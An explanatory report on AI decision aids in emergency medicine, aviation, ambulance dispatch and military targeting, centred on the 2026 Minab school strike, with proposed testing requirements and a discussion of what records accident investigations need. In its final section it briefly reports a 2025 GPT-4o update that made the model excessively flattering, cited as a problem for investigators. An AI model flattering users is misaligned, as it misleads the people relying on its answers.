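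Aids built on large language models add another difficulty, because their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones. Nurses interviewed for *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* feared that such a model might "sound convincing while actually being wrong". A trial in Pakistan suggests that this fear is justified. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors to diagnose six cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who received the original advice. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI and had 75 minutes for the six cases, so wrong advice can also mislead people who are in less of a hurry than a dispatcher.

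### Four forms of help

An AI aid could help in several ways when, for example, an emergency doctor has a minute or two to decide whether an eight-year-old boy hit by a car needs blood.

| Form of help | What the screen might show |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Give blood. Estimated need: 72%" |
| Synthesis of information | "Heart rate 148, high and rising. Blood pressure 84, low and falling. Abdomen tender" |
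| Continuous support for the doctor's own reasoning | From the ambulance's first report onwards: "Pressure falling. Abdomen not yet scanned. Scan takes 3 minutes" |
| Critique of the doctor's choice | After the doctor selects "no blood": "Pressure has fallen at each of the last three readings" |

A recommendation is the quickest form of support to read but takes the longest to check, because the doctor has to work back from the answer to the evidence. A synthesis leaves the conclusion to the doctor, but the designer or the model has still chosen what to include and what to colour red. Continuous support begins before there is anything to decide, when the doctor may have attention to spare. A critique takes no time when the aid finds no problem with the doctor's choice. However, the doctor has to enter that choice before the aid can check it, and by then a nurse may already be fetching the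 blood.

The forms can also overlap. A recommendation shown after the doctor has decided works partly as a critique, which mattered in an experiment on this kind of decision.

### Treating injured children

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated aid with 35 surgeons, physicians and other senior clinicians from six American health systems. Each participant worked through 12 cases based on real injured children. For each case, a recording averaging about 90 seconds gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

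Participants had no aid in three cases. In three others, a display summarised the findings as the recorded voice reported them, highlighting abnormal values and changes. In the remaining six, the same display also showed recommendations about blood and surgery once the recording ended. The researchers had chosen cases that were hard to judge. Each participant received 12 recommendations, and the researchers made three of them wrong, warning participants only that the system could sometimes make mistakes.

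With the synthesis and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no aid (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the synthesis alone, they were 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98), so the true effect could be a large benefit or a slight harm. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant either. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that the combined display improved decisions, but not that adding recommendations to the synthesis helped. Neither display made people slower.

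The recommendations may also not account for the whole benefit. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. Until that point, the display was identical to the one with the synthesis alone. Yet the answers that participants settled on during the recording were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and only 55% of the time in the cases with the synthesis alone. Part of this gap is an artefact, because wrong answers that participants corrected after seeing a recommendation are not counted among these early answers. But participants made only 16 such corrections, too few to explain the whole gap, and the rest may be chance.

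The most useful numbers come from cases where a recommendation contradicted an answer the participant had already given. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 of the 66 cases where the recommendation was right, compared with 2 switches from right to wrong in the 31 cases where their original answer was right and the recommendation wrong. One would hope for this pattern from a critique, but 17 changes of mind are weak evidence. An emergency physician said that a contrary recommendation was useful even if it was wrong, because it made them stop and think, while a surgeon called the same experience "discomfiting".

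Unlike a proper critique, these messages contradicted people without identifying what they might have missed. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues reported in 1999 that laboratory staff identifying antibodies in blood made fewer errors with software that critiqued their steps. That result is encouraging, but a doctor treating a bleeding child may not have time to stop and read a comment, as laboratory staff usually do.

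Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that clinicians scrutinise recommendations more than syntheses. Twelve participants said they had ignored the recommendations, and several worried about relying on them too much. Few had such worries about the synthesis, which one surgical resident called "pretty objective". The researchers based this suggestion on what participants wrote afterwards rather than on a measure of how carefully they checked. They planted errors in the recommendations but did not report planting any in the syntheses, so they could not see whether anyone would have caught a misleading synthesis.

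### Helping pilots before the emergency

A study of airline pilots gives some evidence that a display can mislead people without recommending anything. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and had them choose where to divert in three incidents. Every pilot had a tablet that listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. The pilots were in four groups of eight, each with a different version:

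- The basic version only listed the information.
- The recommendation version marked up to three airports as the best choices once an emergency began.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems at nearby airports in yellow or red throughout the flight, and adjusted the highlights to the type of emergency. It never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave highlights throughout the flight and recommendations in an emergency.

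The researchers tuned the software's scoring formula by hand instead of using machine learning, but the formula had so many criteria that a pilot could hardly tell why one airport scored highest.

In the most urgent incident, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, so the aid made no visible difference to the decision, though it may have affected how quickly they made it. Pilots with the combined version decided about 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone, although this result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.07). Many pilots with the combined version had already picked Casablanca during the quiet part of the flight, in case something went wrong, so the recommendation only confirmed their choice. Pilots who saw the recommendation without this preparation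 had to check it first.

The preparation helped less when something interrupted it. In another incident, an engine failed, and by the time the pilots had dealt with it, the aircraft had moved and they needed to look at the map again. The pilots still decided faster with each of the three AI versions than with the basic one, by 85 to 119 seconds on average.

The last incident tested whether pilots would think of something that the software did not account for. A power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the software favoured nearby Hanover. But the crews of all other flights bound for Hamburg would want to go to Hanover too, and the software had no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only what was in the table.

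| Version of the aid | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Basic | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the basic version was statistically significant, and the groups were too small to rank the three AI versions. Still, four of the eight pilots with continuous support made the mistake without seeing any recommendation, probably partly because the software marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good alternative. Pilots knew the wet runways were harmless, but some found the red hard to ignore and viewed Hanover more favourably.

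This incident was not urgent and the pilots took their time, so haste does not explain the 6 out of 8 result. The study also does not show what would happen if pilots had to choose between several plausible airports in 30 seconds. When the researchers asked what had helped most, 30 of the 32 pilots named having all the information in one place, which even the basic version provided without AI.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

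*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study of what happens when an AI prediction is plainly wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, researchers at Ohio State University, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past cases from intensive care and rate how concerned they were about each patient. The participants did this in four conditions: without AI, with a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with annotations marking relevant data, and with both.

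The researchers measured how well participants' ratings separated patients heading for an emergency from those who were not. Compared with working without AI, participants did this 53 to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

Performance on this measure can fall by more than 100% because the measure is a difference between two average ratings, which can become negative. Suppose that nurses without AI give emergency patients an average concern of 7 and other patients a 4, a difference of 3 points. If the difference falls to zero, performance has fallen by 100%, because the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. If it falls by 120%, the difference is −0.6, which means that nurses are slightly more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

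The model did badly on some cases that nurses found easy, but the nurses did not make up for this weakness. When a misleading prediction accompanied one of these cases, they got it wrong too. Later analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. Morey, Rayo and Woods also argue that the prediction changed how the nurses interpreted the patient's data, and that they were not simply handing over the decision.

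This study is much larger than most studies of professional decisions, and the pattern is consistent with the earlier experiments on automation bias. It is limited as evidence about emergencies because most of the participants were undergraduates, the work was remote monitoring, and the published accounts mention no time limit. Experienced nurses at a bedside could look at the patient, which might protect them from this bias, but they would also have less time to doubt the number on the screen.

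### Where dispatchers want help

In all these experiments, researchers had chosen the point at which the aid would intervene. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) instead studied the work first, to find out where an aid might fit. They looked at a two-person desk that covers all of Wales. The pair monitor nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send specialist teams, by helicopter or car, to about 15 of them.

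They first decide from a single line of text whether to open a call, then whether to seek more information, usually by listening in, and finally whether to send a team. The list can hold 100 calls at a quiet time and 250 at a busy one, but fewer than 50 fit on the screen. During 17 hours of close observation, the pair exchanged information with each other or with someone outside about once every two minutes.

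Staff strongly agreed that an algorithm should help only with the early decisions. Much of what they need to know when sending a team is not in any computer, such as which crew started the shift with faulty equipment and which hospital is short of beds. If they hear a baby crying during a call about a choking child, they ask at once whether that is the patient. They could also ask a colleague to explain a judgment and get a short answer, whereas they expected an algorithm's justification to be long and awkward to question. Checking its evidence might mean scrolling through the call record while other calls waited.

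An imperfect aid is better suited to choosing which calls to open, because a false alarm wastes only a click. Suppose a model marks 90% of the 15 calls that need a team and 5% of the other 1,985. It would mark about 113 calls a day, of which only 13 or 14 would need a team. That rate would be poor for an alarm that interrupts people, but opening 113 calls is much easier than searching 2,000 lines of text. The danger is that the model would also miss one or two calls a day that need a team. Staff may still find these if they keep scanning the whole list, but not if they open only the marked calls.

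The desk has already tried something similar without AI. Ambulance call-takers used to flag calls they thought might interest the specialists, but they flagged too many irrelevant calls and missed many relevant ones, so the service dropped the feature.

Wilson and colleagues did not test an aid, and what staff want does not always help them. They cite a trial by Stig Blomberg and colleagues (2021), in which a model listened to real emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. The model detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did on their own. But when the researchers randomly chose which of its alerts to show, dispatchers who saw them recognised 93% of cardiac arrests, compared with 91% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

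### Do the usual remedies work?

The remedies designers most often propose are explanations, confidence scores, asking the user to decide first, and letting the aid decline to answer. Each takes time, which is scarce in an emergency.

Adding annotations to explain the prediction did not significantly change the nurses' results, even when the annotated data contradicted the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that a solid red bar showing the prediction overwhelmed everything else on the screen. In other studies, explanations have sometimes reduced over-reliance and sometimes increased it. This may be because people use an explanation only if checking it is easier than solving the problem themselves. A pilot can check "crosswind 28 knots" against a weather report in two seconds, but a dispatcher with 200 calls waiting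 does not have time to check a paragraph of explanation.

Explanations also tend to leave out what pilots want to know. Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know what the software took into account, for instance whether the flying time included the approach to the runway. Far fewer asked how the criteria were weighted. A designer could answer the more common question during training, which would take no time in an emergency.

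Confidence scores look more promising in the research that Zhang and colleagues review, but they help only if they are *calibrated*, meaning that the model is right about 90% of the time when it gives a score of 90%. Even a calibrated score can mislead. Suppose a model gives 100 calls a score of 90% and is correct on 90 of them. Ten of the calls come from a new care home whose residents are unlike anyone in the training data, and the model is correct on only three of those, compared with 87 of the other 90. The dispatcher sees the same 90% score on all 100 calls.

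Turning a number into a decision also takes a moment's thought. One physician interviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues said that a label such as "medium risk" would leave them wondering whether the system was recommending the treatment. The nurses in the Ohio State study saw a percentage rather than a definite verdict, but this did not protect them.

Making the user decide first keeps the aid's answer from shaping the first judgment. According to research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, it also makes people less likely to accept the aid's advice, whether the advice is good or bad. Deciding first also takes longer. In one experiment with members of the public under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first responded faster than those who had to answer first, with similar accuracy.

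In fast-moving work, people may decide first without anyone making them. Mastrianni and colleagues' participants made about half of their initial choices before they heard the results of the examination. Forcing an even earlier choice would make people commit on less evidence. The continuous support given to pilots provides the same benefit without forcing an early choice, because it lets people do their own thinking before the emergency, when they have time.

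An aid that *abstains* gives no answer when a case is too uncertain or too unlike its training data. This would prevent some misleading recommendations, but someone still has to handle the case. The operator from the start of this report gets 60 alerts an hour and needs four minutes to examine one properly. If the aid abstains on six alerts, examining them takes 24 minutes. If it abstains on 15, examining them takes the whole hour, and the operator has no time to check any of the other 45.

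None of the experiments above tested an aid that can abstain, so the case for using one in urgent work is largely theoretical. It also depends on the model identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the worst errors often have high confidence scores. A busy user may also read a blank space as "nothing wrong". Requirements for such an aid should limit how often it may abstain at peak workload and ensure that it shows every unanswered case at the top of the list.

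### Testing the person and the aid together

All this makes it hard to predict from a model's accuracy alone whether it will help. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore propose testing people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and looking at each kind of case separately. They call their method Joint Activity Testing. An ambulance service with an aid that ranks calls on a five-level scale could turn the idea into a requirement:

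*At the highest call volume the service expects, dispatchers using the aid must assign the correct priority within 60 seconds on at least 90% of the calls that the aid ranks correctly. On calls that it ranks one level wrong, and separately on calls that it ranks two or more levels wrong, their accuracy must be no more than ten percentage points below that of dispatchers without the aid. The test report must give all three results.*

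An invented set of results shows why the three must stay separate. The test uses 1,000 calls.

| | Aid right | Aid slightly wrong | Aid badly wrong | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 900 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Correct without the aid | 80% | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Correct with the aid | 95% | 70% | 20% | 91.5% |

Average accuracy rises by almost 12 points, and a supplier could honestly advertise that. But on the 20 calls that the aid gets badly wrong, dispatchers' accuracy falls from 85% to 20%, so they mishandle 16 calls with the aid instead of three without it. If those are cardiac arrests that the aid has ranked as minor injuries, the 13 extra errors could cause more deaths than the better handling of other calls prevents. A service might still decide that the aid is worth having, because the aid also corrects 135 calls in the first column, but it cannot sensibly decide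 this from the average.

The third column is the hardest to fill. If the aid makes a bad error on only 20 calls in 1,000, testers have to add more such calls. Suppose dispatchers without the aid get 85% of these calls right, and the aid does no harm. Testers would then need about 200 of these calls handled with the aid and 200 handled without it to have an 80% chance of showing that the aid lowers accuracy by less than ten percentage points. They cannot give all the calls to a few dispatchers, because people who see error after error will stop trusting the aid and will look more careful than they would be at work. Mastrianni and colleagues faced the same problem and settled on an aid that was right 75% of the time. A service whose aid is right 90% of the time would do better to recruit many dispatchers and show each of them only a few bad errors.

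The test workload also has to be realistic. Staff at the Welsh desk open fewer calls when the list is long, so a test on a quiet afternoon would overstate how much they check. Testers should also time the work rather than ask users whether the aid saved time. AI Frontiers describes a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers using AI tools took 19% longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster.

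A service would need to repeat the test after each substantial update, even if the new model is better. Harvard D3 describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters used AI to assess job applications. Those with a visibly poor AI stayed alert, spent longer on each application and checked its claims, while those with a better one worked faster and relied on it more. Dispatchers who caught most of an early version's bad errors may have done so because it made so many.

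## What is known about the AI aid's part in the 2026 Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The US military had prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, a decision aid made by the software company Palantir, so members of Congress soon asked whether AI had selected the school.

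The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its report. Most of what the public knows about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. They may well be right, but outsiders cannot check what they say, and some may have wanted to shift blame towards or away from a particular office or company.

### What Maven does

Maven brings satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports together on one screen. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), it suggested targets before the war, ranked them by importance and issued precise coordinates. Military lawyers and commanders still have to approve targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Maven is therefore a decision aid, but it does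 everything from gathering information to recommending an action.

Maven also contained Claude, Anthropic's language model. Accounts of its role differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents, while Military Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Neither account shows what, if anything, Claude did with the entry for Minab.

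### Following the error

In this table, "established" means that public evidence, such as satellite images or lists of the dead, supports the statement. "Unnamed officials" means that the statement depends on anonymous sources.

| Time | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A barrier goes up between the school building and the naval base it used to belong to | Established |
| 2019 | An analyst notices changes at the site and records them in a system with no link to the main target database | Unnamed officials |
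| Until the strike | The database still classifies the building as military | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Maven recommends the site as a target for the first day | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Staff use Maven to prepare target lists in minutes instead of hours | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Senior commanders bypass warnings that the intelligence is old | Unnamed officials |
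| Before the strike | No civilian-harm specialist reviews the site | Unnamed officials |
| Before the strike | Someone orders the optional check of the intelligence behind the target | Unknown |
| Before the strike | A particular officer approves the target after seeing particular evidence | Unknown |
| 28 February | American Tomahawk missiles hit the school | Unnamed officials, with support from video |
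| 28 February | More than 150 people die | Established |

The death toll is one of the best-established facts. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in war, identified at least 157 of the dead by name. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, but a local prosecutor lowered the figure to 156 in April. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. However, munitions experts recognised a Tomahawk missile in a video of a strike next to the school, and Iran does not have Tomahawks.

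The building had looked like a school for years. According to Just Security, the watchtowers were gone, and the building had three public entrances, blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The school also had a website. The New York Times (2026) reported within two weeks of the strike that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

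Each entry in the DIA's target database has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff. If the two offices were also unsure who was responsible, each could have assumed that the other was checking.

The main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and that the military reviewed the building several times without anyone correcting the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after an analyst raised concerns. His question suggests that the military had a way of rechecking old targets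 and that it did not work.

Reports also differ about what the 2019 note contained. The Decoder's headline describes it as a note that the site was a school. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times in September, reports only that the analyst logged remarks about modifications to the site. A colleague would have removed the target after reading that the site was now a school, but might have kept it after reading only about a modification such as a new wall.

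The officials quoted by Bloomberg said that the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets, which includes assessing how each one serves the aims of the operation, had fallen from hours to minutes. They did not say how long anyone spent checking the Minab entry. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, but planners had started on the lists long before.

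Three sources told CNN in July that senior commanders had received warnings about old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that, according to the sources, the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets. Common Dreams quotes CNN's report that the messages said the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders went ahead out of "expediency" because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war.

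There were at least two other chances to catch the mistake. Commanders can order "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is not clear whether anyone ordered it. Teams of specialists in civilian harm could also have mapped the civilians around the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. According to the officials, nobody from the teams looked at Minab, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them. Their review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

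### Four accounts of who was at fault

| Account | Main claim |
|---|---|
| Albergotti's sources, March | People missed the changes at the site and left an old entry in the database. AI was not to blame |
| Officials in the Pentagon's investigation, September | Overreliance on AI was one of several failures, along with old intelligence, haste and cuts in staff |
| Palantir, September | The company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and nothing shows that its software was at fault |
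| United Nations fact-finding mission, September | The United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and this "went beyond negligence" |

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explain where the false information came from, and they were probably right about that. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, so the military might have struck the school without any AI. But this doesn't explain why nobody caught a roughly ten-year-old mistake at any later stage, and officials in the investigation say the overreliance on AI occurred at those later stages.

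Albergotti's sources were former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and some of what they described was normal practice. They said reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. They did not know whether anyone had asked. Bloomberg's sources took part in the investigation but could describe only some of its findings.

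Palantir's statement is about the division of work, and two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. The UN mission applied a legal duty that belongs to the attacker. Under the customary laws of war, an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and a contract with a software company cannot remove that duty. The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike amounted to a war crime, though only a court could convict anyone of it.

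### Why "human or AI?" is a poor question

Bloomberg reports that some people at Centcom expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. Palantir says this was not its job. If both statements are true, some staff were relying on a check that nobody was making.

An investigator who attributed the strike to human error would recommend that staff verify their targets. But staff who believed the software had verified the targets had little reason to repeat the work, especially with hundreds to prepare. Several people apparently shared this belief, so the case would probably pass the substitution test. If the investigator instead attributed the strike to AI error, they would look for a fault in the software and might find none, because Maven may have processed the entry as its designers intended.

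Nobody has explained where the belief came from. It could have come from training, a sales demonstration, an earlier version of the software or a colleague's guess, and each would need a different remedy. The two people familiar with the contracts said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

CNN's account is hard to reconcile with this one. If the target-development platform was already warning people about old intelligence, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to do so. The warnings may have come from other software, reached only senior commanders, or covered the target list as a whole. One of the accounts may also be wrong. The explanation matters to designers because a missing warning calls for a new display, but adding another warning would achieve very little if commanders had already ignored one.

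Maven's accuracy figures do little to explain the strike. Military Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures measure image recognition, but the school was at a fixed location that already had a label, and no account so far suggests that Maven got the label wrong by misreading a picture. Maven seems to have passed on a human mistake and ranked the site highly.

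Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision also settles little, because a commander who approves a target from a summary of old data has made that decision without learning anything that could change it. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

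### The unpublished report

The US military usually assesses a strike in three stages. The first two took about a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third, in which analysts review all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July, Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One of his sources said Centcom had blocked anyone from looking into the strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Centcom, was meant to replace the third stage.

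That general submitted his findings to Centcom in April. The official said the report had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which needed further examination. This is a reasonable description of the case, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth wanted to hold the report until after the elections. Both houses of Congress were considering bills to force its release. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it.

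### What requirements follow?

A designer can draft requirements before the report comes out, as long as the requirements don't all depend on one disputed account. The numbers below are illustrative.

*Beside every fixed target, the aid must show the date of the newest image that an analyst has compared with the database entry. If that image is more than 90 days old, the aid must keep the target off the strike list until an analyst has made a new comparison.*

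The first sentence alone would probably not have stopped the strike. If CNN's sources are right, commanders already knew the intelligence was old. A warning about age is also of little use when much of the list is old, since it appears beside good targets as well as bad ones, and people learn to dismiss alerts that are usually false. The second sentence is much stronger because it requires someone to act before proceeding. An analyst who compared a current image with an old one would have seen a new wall, separate entrances and a sports pitch. But analysts had reportedly reviewed the building before without correcting the entry, so the requirement would have to make them record what the building is for, not only that they looked at it.

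*When a note in another intelligence system, a public map or a business listing contradicts the database about what a building is for, the aid must show both entries and hold the target until an analyst has resolved the conflict in writing.*

This requirement is the one most likely to have saved the school, because it would have raised doubt about this building in particular rather than the whole list. Albergotti reports that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The requirement would have worked less well if the aid had relied only on the 2019 note, which may have mentioned only construction. An enemy could also register false schools to protect its bases, but conflicting information only sends the target to an analyst, so the false entries would just take up the analyst's time. Testers could plant 60 known contradictions in a trial database. If the aid caught all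 of them, testers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 20 contradictions of that kind.

Palantir has reportedly built a similar check since the strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and has already caught some, but did not say how many it missed. Staff who wrongly expected such a check before the strike now have more reason to expect one, and may look even less carefully themselves. The military therefore needs to know how often errors get past both the software and the staff.

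*For every target, the aid must list the checks that it has not made. In a test after training, at least 95% of users must correctly identify which checks the aid makes and which are their own job.*

This addresses the false expectation directly, but it probably would not have been enough to stop the strike. A user who learned that nobody had checked the building's current use would still have needed the time and authority to act. Users would also soon stop noticing the same list beside every target. The test would be more valuable than the display, because it would show managers months before a war that their staff were relying on a check that did not exist.

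*The aid must not put forward more targets in a day than the reviewers on duty can examine, at a rate measured in exercises.*

If a proper review takes 30 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or ten hours for 50 reviewers. In ten hours, Centcom's one remaining specialist in civilian harm could have reviewed 20 targets, and the earlier team of ten could have reviewed 200. A limit would have made this shortage obvious, but it is hard to say whether it would have saved the school. Iran's naval forces were high on Centcom's list, so the site could easily have been among the first 200, and a reviewer who had only the old database entry would have approved it as a target.

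Commanders would also have objected to the limit, with some reason. They wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond, and a smaller first wave would have left more of them able to fire back. But most of the review could have been done before the last few days. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, and the United States had prepared for a war with Iran for decades. A moving missile launcher has to be assessed in minutes, but a building can be checked months in advance and rechecked quickly just before a strike. The limit would do most good if it led commanders to start earlier and keep more reviewers.

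### Does AI targeting harm more civilians?

One strike cannot show whether Maven makes such mistakes more or less common. The US military had earlier introduced Maven's image recognition in Somalia, in December 2017, while fighting the armed group Al Shabaab. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars and the news site The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) compared Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results. The deaths per strike in this table are calculated from its other figures.

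| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled because there were about 2.4 times as many strikes and each killed about 1.3 times as many civilians on average. Most of the increase therefore came from the number of strikes, which Maven could have helped raise, since one of its aims is to find more targets. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153), but this is weaker evidence because a difference of that size could easily be chance.

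Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Donald Trump reportedly reclassified parts of the country as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The retired general Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the standard of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The looser rules also applied for about nine months of the "before" period, so the period does not show what strikes were like under the old rules.

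Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the comparison could not have detected a moderate reduction, because looser rules could have hidden it. The analysis also has limited relevance to Minab, because in Somalia the software searched drone video for people and vehicles, while at Minab it handled a building that had been in a database for years.

A better study would compare strikes planned with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Researchers outside the military cannot do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

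## What must be recorded and disclosed so that an accident with an AI aid can be investigated?

The public still does not know what evidence the officer who approved the Minab target had seen. Even an investigator with full access to the military's computers could find out only if the software had stored what it displayed. The same is true of any decision aid, so someone has to decide before an accident which records to keep, for how long, and who may read them.

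### What an investigator has to reconstruct

Suppose an ambulance service uses an aid that listens to emergency calls and ranks them from 1, the most urgent, to 5. At 2:14 a.m. a woman reports that her father has gone grey and is sweating. The aid ranks the call 4, the dispatcher accepts this after six seconds, and the man dies of a heart attack before an ambulance arrives.

| Question | Records that would answer it |
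|---|---|
| What did the aid receive? | The audio, the transcript the software made from it, and any data it fetched from elsewhere |
| What did it produce? | Every ranking it gave the call, with the time, the model version and the settings |
| What did the dispatcher see, and for how long? | The contents of her screen at each moment, including what she had scrolled past |
| What did she do? | Clicks, overrides and conversations, with times, and the number of other calls waiting |

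If the service kept only "priority 4, accepted 02:14:31", the investigator could not tell which of several failures had occurred. The software may have transcribed "grey" as "great". It may have transcribed the word correctly, and the model then assigned the wrong priority to the symptoms. Or the model may have raised the call to priority 2 ten seconds later, when the dispatcher was already looking at another call. Better speech recognition would fix the transcription error, but it would not help a dispatcher notice the changed priority.

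Aircraft carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and the positions of the controls, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores what the crew said and heard. Neither reliably records what the pilots saw. On Air France 447, the data recorder stored the speed on the left-hand display but not on the right-hand one, which was in front of the copilot who was flying. It also did not store the position of the flight director's bars. The French investigators recommended recording both, and fitting cameras to film the instrument panel.

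After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, investigators lost the cockpit voice recording because the recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time. An aid's records need to last much longer, because a family may not complain about a badly ranked call until months later. Storage should rarely be an obstacle for an aid like this one. If each of 2,000 calls a day takes up five megabytes, a year of records comes to less than four terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

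### Why replaying the case may fail

If the service keeps only the audio and runs it through the aid again after an accident, the aid may give a different answer from the one the dispatcher saw.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much the choices vary, and a number called the seed fixes the particular choices. Even with both on record, small differences in how computers round numbers can change an answer. Suppose the aid ranks this call dangerously low on one run in 50. An investigator who replays it 20 times has about a two in three chance of never seeing the error (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

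Developers also change models without changing the name users see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI was not sure of the cause but suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. The next month, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up South African politics in unrelated conversations after someone modified its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A log that recorded only the model's version would not have shown that change.

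The data an aid draws on can also change. If someone corrects an out-of-date database entry after an accident, the aid will give the right answer on replay, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the operator ignored good advice. The service therefore needs a copy of the data as it was at the time.

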